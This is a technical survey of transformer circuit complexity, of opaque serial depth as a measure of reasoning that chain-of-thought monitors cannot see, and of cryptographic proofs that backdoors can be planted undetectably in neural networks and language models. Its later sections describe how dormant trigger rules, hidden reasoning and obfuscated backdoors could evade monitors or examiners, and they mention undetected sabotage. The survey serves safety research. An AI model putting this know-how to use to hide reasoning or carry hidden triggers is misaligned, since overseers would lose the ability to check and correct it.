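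The circuit must also be uniform, so Merrill and Sabharwal describe a machine that prints it with O(log n) bits of memory. The machine uses counters to step through the layers, positions and attention heads. It doesn't have enough memory to store where it put each earlier gate, so it pads all subcircuits of the same kind to equal size with unused gates, which lets it calculate the number of any gate it needs. It fills in a table by computing the entry for each possible input in turn, which works only if the tabulated functions themselves need little memory.

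Such transformers therefore cannot solve every system of linear equations exactly, unless uniform TC0 contains all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limit to parallelism. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, although parallelism also makes large-scale training practical.

### Changing the precision

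*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that transformers remain in TC0 even when the precision of their numbers grows polynomially with n. The proof also uses a stricter form of uniformity, in which a machine must answer any question about the circuit's wiring in O(log n) steps.

Tables no longer work here, since a table for an n-bit number has 2ⁿ rows. Chiang instead uses the constant-depth circuits for multiplication and division. The difficult operation is adding n floating-point numbers. If exponents have 100 bits, lining up the digits of two numbers can take about 2¹⁰⁰ columns. Chiang therefore groups numbers with nearby exponents into blocks. Each block spans only polynomially many digits, so the circuit can add its members exactly. The blocks are so far apart that the one with the largest total determines the rounded sum, unless that total is exactly halfway between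 two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next block's total determines which way to round.

Chiang also covers average-hard attention, an idealised version in which each position attends equally to the positions with the highest relevance and ignores the rest. In a model without normalisation, a circuit can compute this exactly by storing every number as a fraction. With n tokens, the fractions can become about n times longer with each layer. For 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, the bound allows their length to grow by a factor of 10⁹⁶. This growth is still polynomial in n because the number of layers is fixed.

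If TC0 is smaller than NC1, these transformers cannot evaluate arbitrarily long formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), although they can check that the brackets match. Even without that assumption, no transformer with one fixed set of weights can compute the permanent of every matrix in a single pass. This follows from Chiang's bound and a 1999 theorem by Eric Allender, cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, that the permanent lies outside TC0 under the stricter form of uniformity.

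Li and colleagues instead consider transformers whose precision stays fixed as the prompt grows and which round after every addition. Such transformers are in AC0, so they cannot compute parity on long inputs. The proof relies on rounded addition preserving order. If one running total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the model adds the same number to both and rounds. To track parity, reading a 1 would have to swap the totals for "even" and "odd", which would reverse their order.

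### Blank tokens as gates and wires

These upper bounds leave open whether transformers can compute everything in TC0. A transformer has only as much workspace as its prompt has positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ gates. Padding adds workspace by appending blank tokens, such as a long row of dots, to the prompt before the model runs. These tokens carry no information about the task, but the model computes a vector for each of them in every layer.

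London and Kanade use the blank tokens to simulate a circuit. Each one stands for a gate or a wire, and its positional encoding records which. The alarm circuit from the first section has three gates and five wires, so it takes eight blank tokens. It computes y₁ = x₁ OR x₂, y₂ = NOT x₃ and y₃ = y₁ AND y₂. With the door open, the window shut and the system on, the prompt is 1, 0, 0, and the simulation takes four transformer layers:

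1. The three wire tokens that lead from the inputs copy the values 1, 0 and 0.
2. The token for y₁ adds its two inputs, gets 1 and outputs 1. The token for y₂ gets 0 and outputs 1.
3. The two wire tokens that lead to y₃ copy the values of y₁ and y₂.
4. The token for y₃ adds them, gets 2 and outputs 1.

Two transformer layers thus simulate one circuit layer. The construction uses wire tokens because a gate in AC0 or TC0 may have thousands of inputs, too many to list in the short encoding of a gate token. Each wire token only has to record the two ends of its wire.

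At fixed precision, the sum at a gate token can record whether any input is 1, or whether any is 0, which is enough for OR and AND. With about log n bits, it can record how many inputs are 1, which is enough for a threshold gate. London and Kanade prove that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly the functions in AC0 at fixed precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. For the AC0 result, they assume that a total that gets too large stays at the largest representable number. If it instead wrapped around to the smallest, the model could count modulo a fixed number and so compute functions outside AC0.

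Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, obtain TC0 with a single set of weights for all prompt lengths. They cannot store a different circuit for each length in the positional encodings, so they start from a logical formula. For example, "some token occurs twice" means that there are positions i < j that hold the same token. This formula has two variables, so the program adds n² blank tokens to a prompt of n tokens, one for every pair (i, j), which is a million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

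At each blank token, the model divides the token's number by n to get i, the quotient, and j, the remainder. It then retrieves the tokens at positions i and j and compares them. To check whether a suitable j exists for a given i, an attention head averages the results over all blank tokens with that i. One success among 1,000 results gives an average of 0.001, so the model checks whether the average exceeds 0.0005. Another layer does the same for i. To test whether a condition holds for most pairs, the model compares the average with 1/2. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that formulas with this "for most pairs" operation express exactly the functions in uniform TC0.

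Training a model to use blank tokens is harder than proving that a suitable model exists. London and Kanade trained small two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. Without blank tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. With one blank token per bit, the models did much better, but only when the training data also gave the correct intermediate value for each blank token. For the jth blank token, this value was whether the input contained at least j 1s. These values are the outputs of the first layer of the threshold circuit for parity. When trained on only the final answer, no model beat chance at any length.

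Computation in blank tokens leaves nothing readable in the text, so it could in principle hide reasoning. London and Kanade think this risk is limited because blank tokens help only with tasks that split into parallel parts, and training texts mostly set out reasoning step by step. Their argument is about what ordinary training is likely to produce, so it does not apply to weights that someone chose deliberately.

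### Which design choices matter

The constructions by London and Kanade and by Merrill and Sabharwal differ in attention type, in vector width and in uniformity. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, show that few of these choices matter once a transformer has polynomially many blank tokens. Precision and depth largely decide what it can compute:

| Number of layers | Fixed precision | Precision that grows at least like log n |
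|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to (log n)ᵈ, by repeating a block | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

ACᵈ and TCᵈ circuits use the same gates as AC0 and TC0 and have polynomial size, but their depth may grow like (log n)ᵈ. The table holds for both standard softmax and average-hard attention, and for any width up to a polynomial in n.

The vector at each position must have at least about log₂ n bits in total to distinguish n positions. For a million positions, this means 20 bits, which could be one 20-bit number or twenty 1-bit numbers. As n grows, lengthening the numbers leads to TC0 even if their count stays fixed, while adding more numbers of fixed length leads only to AC0.

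Svete and colleagues replace width with precision by encoding position m as a point on a circle, with coordinates √(1/m) and √(1 − 1/m). An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of their points, which is 1 if the positions are the same and less than 1 otherwise (about 0.998 for positions 4 and 5). Neighbouring points get closer together further along the prompt, so the coordinates need more digits. Multiplying the scores by a large factor then makes every softmax weight except the highest round to zero.

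Only the intermediate values need this growing precision, and the weights can stay short. Similarly, developers often compress a model's weights to a few bits each but compute with longer numbers.

Cryptographers believe that TC0 contains pseudorandom functions. If it does, a padded transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute one, and no efficient examiner with only black-box access could tell the transformer's answers from random ones.

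### Repeating layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, and the number of repetitions depends on the prompt length n. If that number is proportional to log n, it only doubles when the prompt grows from a thousand tokens to a million. Each repetition adds a constant amount of circuit depth, so a transformer with (log n)ᵈ repetitions can compute only functions in ACᵈ or TCᵈ.

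To show that looped transformers reach these classes, Svete and colleagues adapt a method from the 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal. The method starts with the problem of finding which points in a network of one-way roads can be reached from which others. After t rounds, the transformer can have recorded every pair of points connected by a route of at most 2ᵗ roads. In the next round, it checks each pair for a midpoint that joins two such routes. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points, but checking every midpoint for every pair takes on the order of a billion blank tokens.

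A machine with O(log n) bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states, and its computation is a path through them. The looped transformer can therefore compute such a machine's output, including the wiring of any circuit in a logspace-uniform family, and then evaluate that circuit level by level. Because the transformer can construct the wiring itself, the looser and stricter forms of uniformity give the same classes here.

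With log n repetitions, a transformer can also solve the cup problem, which a fixed number of layers probably cannot do for every n.

### Why transformers need the padding

For every fixed k, some function in nonuniform AC0 needs more than nᵏ gates. Transformers without blank tokens, with fixed precision and vectors of about log n numbers, all translate into circuits whose size is bounded by the same fixed power of n, so they cannot compute every function in AC0. London and Kanade prove this for families of transformers that may use unrelated weights at each input length.

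London and Kanade cannot prove the same for TC0 at logarithmic precision. Simulating attention takes at least on the order of n² wires, because every position can affect every other, but the general lower bounds they cite for TC0 are only slightly above n wires. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding cannot compute everything in TC0, unless circuits whose size is a fixed power of n are enough for the whole class.

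Wider vectors can also provide workspace. Li and colleagues show that if width can grow polynomially, transformers match AC0 and TC0 without any blank tokens, although each prompt length may then need its own unrelated model. Neither kind of workspace replaces depth. At fixed precision, for any number of layers, some deeper transformer can compute more, even if both models have polynomially many blank tokens.

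### What written reasoning steps add

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike blank tokens, these steps depend on earlier results, because the model reads each token it has written before producing the next. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed precision and vectors of about log n numbers can simulate any circuit with T gates in T such steps, however deep the circuit is.

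The model writes the value of one gate per step. The positional encoding gives the next gate's type and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feedforward step computes the gate. For the alarm with input 1, 0, 0, the model writes 1 for each of y₁, y₂ and y₃ in turn. Once a value is in the text, the next step can use it from the bottom layer, so the chain of computation can be as long as the text.

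With polynomially many steps, transformers can therefore compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can. The cup problem takes a number of steps proportional to n. The method would be too slow to be practical for the circuit of a real model. At 17,000 tokens per second, a transformer would take about 6,000 years to evaluate the 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates of the 8-billion-weight example and produce one token of the original model's output.

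A few chain-of-thought steps add little computational power. If a model writes 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1, there are about a million possible sequences, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each sequence, it tests whether the model would have written every token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Only one sequence passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. For a prompt of n = 1,000,000 tokens, 20 is about log₂ n, so log n steps increase the circuit's size only polynomially and its depth by a constant. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a linear number adds more on sequential problems.

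Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. The models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five cups. The written steps also gave the models more information during training, so a comparison group had to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not read them back as input. This group still did much worse than the models that wrote out the steps, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the longer computation.

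### Growing families and single models

All of these classes concern ever longer prompts, so even a strict impossibility result may not apply to a deployed model, which has a fixed size and a maximum context length. London and Kanade mention a proof that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to follow any process with finitely many states, such as the arrangement of the cups. If each round of combining neighbouring rearrangements took two layers, a 32-layer model could handle 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rearrangements, and the theorem that no fixed number of layers is enough would apply only to longer prompts.

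It isn't clear which column of the table a real model belongs in. A model with 16-bit precision and a context length of 65,536 tokens fits both the fixed-precision and logarithmic-precision descriptions, because 16 is a constant and also log₂ of 65,536. The type of arithmetic matters too. Svete and colleagues use fixed-point numbers and warn that their upper bounds may not hold for the floating-point numbers used in most actual models. Chiang's proof covers floating-point numbers but assumes that each sum is rounded only once, at the end. Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 bound holds at logarithmic precision if a floating-point model rounds after every addition, as real hardware does.

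## How much unseen reasoning fits in one forward pass?

A forward pass is one run of the network, from its input to the scores for the next token. During a pass, information in a transformer moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. It can return to the first layer only as a token the model writes and then reads. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought, where a person or a program can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

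What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on the depth of the model's circuit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure for this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a readable intermediate step.

### The definition

The wires in their circuits carry numbers instead of bits, and there are two kinds of gate. One kind combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. The function may consist of several pieces, as ReLU does, if each piece is analytic, which means that power series describe it. For a network f with S parameters, the depth is

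Depth(f) = min over C of the longest path in C,

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in S. Because of the minimum, the depth belongs to the function and not to the program that computes it, so nobody has to decide what counts as a layer.

When a model writes many tokens, its computation forms one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token. An analyst chooses which nodes count as readable, normally the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each readable node is a function of the readable nodes before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions. If a model writes 10,000 readable tokens and each pass has a depth of 4,490, the whole computation may include a chain of about 45 million operations, but its opaque serial depth is still 4,490.

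### Why the circuit's size and precision need limits

A look-up table for a function of n bits, built from two-input gates, is slightly more than n levels deep, with about log₂ n levels of AND gates and at most n levels of OR gates. Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, reads up to 32,768 tokens of 18 bits each, or about 590,000 bits. A look-up table for an input of that length would be far deeper than the model, so the size limit makes little difference here.

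The size limit does matter for a model that reasons for a long time without writing anything readable. If such a model ran 1,000 consecutive passes of depth 4,490, its direct circuit would be about 4.5 million levels deep. The lookup table would have only about 590,000 levels, but it would need up to 2^590,000 rows. Without a size limit, the model's depth would be counted as about 590,000 levels, based on a table too large to build.

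A limit that is "polynomial in S" has no definite meaning for a single network, because every number is smaller than some power of S. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Redwood Research, therefore sets a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates.

The numbers on the wires must also have limited precision. If a wire could carry a number with unlimited digits, a circuit could use 21 levels of scaling and addition to pack all 590,000 bits into one number. One more gate could then apply any function to that number, giving a depth of 22 without a large circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all numbers have the same fixed precision. Sheffield and colleagues do so by defining each gate as an arbitrary function from two 32-bit values to one.

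### A small example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 level) and applies ReLU (1 level), which makes 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds the products in pairs (2 levels) and applies ReLU (1 level), which makes 4.
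3. The output multiplies four values by weights (1 level) and adds the products (2 levels), which makes 3.

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they add no more depth than one unit would.

The true depth of this network is 1, because its output is a piecewise-linear function of a single input and the definition allows any such function as a single gate. This shortcut doesn't work for networks with many inputs, but it shows how far a layer-by-layer count can exceed the minimum.

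### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand for four models, treating every token as readable:

| Model | Layers | Maximum context (tokens) | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

Much of the depth comes from long sums. The smallest model's vectors have 1,152 entries, and adding 1,152 products in pairs takes 11 levels. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers is 169 levels deep. In the other four, attention covers the whole context, and each is 181 levels deep. The 26 layers total 4,442 levels, and looking up the tokens and scoring the vocabulary add 48.

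The bound grows slowly with context length and model size. Doubling the context adds 8 levels to the 1B model, and the 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open-weight models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. By their measure, none of the open models that reason in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000.

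These depths count a whole addition or multiplication as one level, so they understate the depth in Boolean gates. If each operation took 20 levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, the 4,490 levels would become about 90,000.

Any correct circuit gives an upper bound, but finding the shallowest one is intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, while doing so by hand can take hours. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it doesn't make simple rearrangements such as including a unit's constant in the sum instead of adding it afterwards.

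For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues reduce the bound on depth from 4,490 to 1,954. They let two 16-bit numbers share a wire, and let one gate multiply both by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU. They also calculate the normalisation factors alongside the matrix multiplications. These changes reduce a layer with short-range attention from 169 levels to 73. Two models' figures are therefore comparable only if they were calculated by the same rules and with similar effort. For models whose design is secret, they suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

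### How the architecture changes the depth

With L layers, vectors of D numbers, T tokens in total and C reasoning steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these bounds:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent layers | O((L + T) log D) |
| Reasoning in continuous vectors | O(L·C(log T + log D)) |
| Persistent memory of unreadable vectors | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

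A recurrent layer carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can grow by a step with every token in the text. In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its last layer's vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token, and each step adds the depth of a full pass. With persistent memory, a model can store a vector, retrieve it in a later conversation, process it further and store it again, so the path can keep growing. Memories written as ordinary text don't extend the unreadable path.

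The bound for recurrent layers is often too pessimistic. In the simplest case, a layer updates its state h to ah + b, where a and b depend on the current token. Two updates in a row give

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂),

which has the same form as a single update. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs and get through 32,768 of them in 15 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly assign only moderately higher depth to Mamba, a recurrent design that allows this kind of parallel evaluation, even when a program actually runs it one token at a time.

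Looped transformers multiply the depth of the repeated block by the number of repetitions. They became a public issue in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used the technique in part of its Astra model. Several experts cited in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

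The amount of unseen reasoning depends on which results each repetition can use, as well as on the number of repetitions. In one published variant, early repetitions at one position can use the results of late repetitions at previous positions. Information can then return to early repetitions without becoming a token, and the depth of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

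The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active at a time. Its depth bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones.

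The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experts, because the two models differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 out of 2.75. Much of the rest probably comes from Gemma's extra normalisation steps. The calculation also used only 512 tokens of context, but using 128,000 would add only about 450 levels if every layer attended to the whole text. Experts run in parallel, so a designer can add parameters without adding layers. But a layer with experts is not shallower than an ordinary layer, so a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers might have no advantage.

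### Deciding which steps are readable

The measured depth of unseen reasoning can depend more on which nodes count as readable than on any calculation. In one proposed method, the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because the model's training on text never included such mixtures. For 1,000 reasoning steps, the two choices give depths that differ by a factor of 1,000.

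Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content alone, and whether training pushed the node towards imitating human text or towards something else. Sheffield and colleagues turn the second test into a more specific, fairly permissive rule that a developer can apply before training. The node must start out producing text or other material that people understand, its range of outputs must not grow beyond such material, and developers must not retrain the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data.

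Their rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if it turns into gibberish during ordinary training. Normal-looking tokens can also carry a second meaning. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words much as people do, because the models learned from human writing, but say this isn't guaranteed. A low opaque serial depth therefore means that long reasoning must leave a trace in the text, though a reader may not understand it.

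### What fits within the limit

Depth does not limit how much a model computes in parallel. Gemma 3 1B performs roughly a billion multiplications per token within its 4,490 levels. Many tasks that look sequential also have shallow solutions. For example, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected using depth that grows only logarithmically with the input length.

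Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of depth O(log n) cannot solve every planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. But the theorem is about how depth must grow as problems get larger, so it doesn't show that a particular plan needs more than 4,490 levels. No one has a method for working out how many levels a plan to deceive a monitor would take.

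A higher figure also doesn't always mean more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has two small normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds about 100 levels. Together they add 12,200 levels, although each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

They hope that the most dangerous actions, such as planning and carrying out undetected sabotage, need long reasoning that a shallow model would have to write down. They accept that some harmful actions don't need such reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that even on hard tasks, the visible text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

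A dormant rule, which changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase appears, needs very little depth. For a phrase of eight tokens and a context of 32,768, a circuit can compare the tokens in one level, combine the eight results at each possible starting point in three, and combine all the starting points in 15. Those 19 levels are less than half a percent of the bound for Gemma 3 1B, and they can run in parallel with the model's normal work. The rule's response can be shallow too, even if it took a lot of planning to devise, because the weights are constants in the circuit and the depth of a forward pass does not include the computation used to choose them.

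## Why do results about hidden code carry over to language models?

A dormant rule takes up very little of a model's depth, but an examiner who has all the weights might still find it. Cryptographers face a similar problem in ordinary software when they try to hide a piece of code from people who can read the whole program. In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asks whether the trainer of a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

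Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest firm could make the model approve any application that contains a certain tiny change, and then sell the secret to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, because past applications almost never contain the change.

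### What counts as undetectable

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one. Both use random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights, so each can produce many different models. An examiner runs a test A, which takes a model and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every test A that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

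A test that flags 3% of honest models and 3% of backdoored ones is useless for telling them apart, and the definition requires every efficient test to flag the two kinds at nearly equal rates. The trainer can raise the security parameter λ to make detection harder. The term negl(λ) stands for a function that eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c. The function 1/2^λ qualifies, but 1/λ¹⁰ does not, even though it is already about 10⁻²¹ at λ = 128. Because the definition describes what happens as λ grows, a theorem that uses it does not give a detection probability for any particular model.

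The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on which kind of access A has to the model.

The result also depends on what the honest procedure produces. If it produces ordinary trained weights while the dishonest one produces a network of converted logic gates, the examiner can tell them apart just by checking whether the weights are whole numbers. This check doesn't help if both procedures produce networks of gates.

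### Results for black-box and white-box examiners

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every procedure for training a classifier, whatever the architecture, has a dishonest version that plants a backdoor undetectable to anyone who can only query the classifier. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since no efficient method is known for recovering the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

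Their proof gives slightly more than the definition requires. Even an examiner who has the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But the examiner may well notice that something has been added to the model, because the backdoor in the proof is not disguised. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing inputs that trigger it doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

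The white-box results are much narrower, covering two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In one, called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and adjusts only the output weights. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can detect the tampering, even given the weights and training data, if certain lattice problems are hard. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short step from one point to another.) The second result is about random ReLU networks and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

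A client could therefore verify every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model, unless they also verified the source of the random numbers. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the lattice-based backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power, because an outsider who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model at least as well.

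Neither white-box result covers a deep network in which every layer has been trained. Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation to extend their results, but judged the guarantees of its best-known form, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), "not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability".

### What iO guarantees

Ideally, a scrambled program would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts, the paper that formalised this ideal also proved that no method can achieve it for all programs, and proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as a weaker goal.

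An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm, usually a randomised one, that turns a circuit C into another circuit iO(C). It has to meet two requirements:

- **Correctness.** iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- **Indistinguishability.** If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every string of input bits, no efficient test can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than a negligible advantage.

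*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) uses the same definition but also requires the tests to fail when they are run on quantum computers.

The second requirement needs its equal-size condition because a larger circuit generally has a larger obfuscated version, so an examiner could otherwise tell two circuits apart by comparing lengths. Adding one idle gate to the smaller of the two alarm circuits from the first section makes them equal in size, and after obfuscation nobody could efficiently tell which one the designer had started from.

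The iO guarantee applies only if two circuits give the same output on every bit string, including strings that encode no prompt. The 81-gate and 4-gate weather circuits agree on all nine prompts, but the designer must also make them agree on the other 55 strings before the guarantee can apply. A single disagreement voids it, even if nobody could ever find the string that causes it.

A backdoored model disagrees with the clean one on inputs that contain the trigger, so the two are not equivalent and iO alone cannot hide the difference. The iO guarantee also covers only pairs of obfuscated circuits, so it gives no reason to think that an obfuscated circuit looks like an ordinary trained network.

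iO is easy to achieve if speed doesn't matter. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as C in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It therefore returns the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so its output doesn't reveal which one it was given. For a language model, checking a single candidate could require comparing outputs on every possible prompt.

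The same construction shows that iO does not by itself guarantee that anything can be hidden. If P were equal to NP, finding the first equivalent circuit would be efficient, so efficient iO would exist. But one-way functions would not exist, because any easily computed function would also be easy to reverse. A theorem about hidden behaviour therefore has to assume something more than iO.

### How the guarantee passes from circuits to networks

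Kalavasis and colleagues obfuscate a neural network by converting it to a Boolean circuit, applying indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to the circuit, and converting the result back to a network. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a developer trains a model by any method, obfuscates it this way and releases only the obfuscated network.

The iO guarantee is about circuits, but it still holds after the obfuscated circuits are translated back into networks. Suppose an efficient test could tell two of the final networks apart. Then anyone with the two obfuscated circuits could tell them apart too, by translating them into networks and running the test. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can do this when the original circuits are equivalent and equal in size, so no efficient test can tell the networks apart either.

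This argument requires the translation from circuit to network to be efficient and to use no secret information. If the translation took exponential time, the combined test would be too slow to contradict the guarantee. Polynomial overhead is enough, even with a large exponent, because the guarantee excludes all polynomial-time tests.

The network is translated into a circuit so that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can take it as input. Any rounding error the translation introduces affects the honest and dishonest versions equally, because both start from the same circuit.

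This argument applies beyond backdoors. Whenever cryptographers prove that no efficient test can distinguish two kinds of circuit, the same holds for the networks translated from them.

### Theorem 4.9

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues about language models has four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist.
- An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists for circuits of polynomial size.
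- A steganographic function exists, meaning a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt and recover it exactly.
- The honest developer releases the trained model f only in obfuscated form.

Let f̂ be any second language model, whose behaviour the dishonest developer wants to conceal. Then there is a backdoored model f′ with these properties:

- The time needed to produce f′ is polynomial in the number of input bits, the sizes of the circuits for f and f̂, the vocabulary size |T| and the security parameters.
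- No efficient test with white-box access can distinguish f′ from the honest obfuscated version of f.
- On every prompt that carries the trigger, f′ gives exactly the same output as f̂.

The theorem puts no restriction on f̂, which could differ from f on every prompt. Depth does not limit f̂ either, since these networks are as deep as their circuits.

The theorem assumes a weaker form of steganography than the word usually implies. The formal definition requires exact recovery of the hidden bits, but the altered prompt doesn't have to read like ordinary text. Undetectability in the theorem applies to the model, not to the prompts, so someone who watches the prompts might still notice something odd.

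The theorem for language models also doesn't guarantee non-replicability, which Kalavasis and colleagues prove for classifiers. They leave the language model case to future work because it isn't clear how to define the property for text.

### The logic of the proof

The proof is short. It compares three circuits:

- the honest circuit;
- a decoy, which is the honest circuit with an added branch that no input can reach;
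- the backdoored circuit, which has a similar branch that some secret input can reach.

The decoy never uses its extra branch, so it gives the same output as the honest circuit on every bit string. If the two also have the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

The decoy and the backdoored circuit are not equivalent, so iO does not help with this pair. Here the proof relies on one-way functions, which make it possible for a reachable branch to look like an unreachable one to every efficient test. A test's advantage in telling the honest model from the backdoored one is at most the sum of its advantages in the two comparisons. Both are negligible, and so is their sum. (The proof also allows for a negligible chance that the decoy's branch turns out to be reachable after all.)

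The iO guarantee applies only to circuits of equal size, but the published proof applies it to two circuits of different sizes. The decoy is larger than the honest circuit because it contains a branch leading to the whole of f̂. The standard fix is to add idle gates to the honest circuit before obfuscating it. This repairs the proof, but the theorem then covers only developers who add enough idle gates to match the size of a second model that they don't have.

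### Why NP-hardness is not enough

One might try to replace the assumption about one-way functions with the more familiar P ≠ NP. Suppose that reaching a branch depends on whether some puzzle has a solution, and that deciding this is NP-hard in general. An examiner would then seem to have to solve an NP-hard problem to detect the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why assuming P ≠ NP is not enough to make hidden code undetectable. Under that assumption, every efficient algorithm fails on some puzzles, but different algorithms may fail on different ones. The hard puzzles could also be so rare that nobody knows how to produce them. Undetectability requires a single method of producing puzzles that no efficient algorithm can solve.

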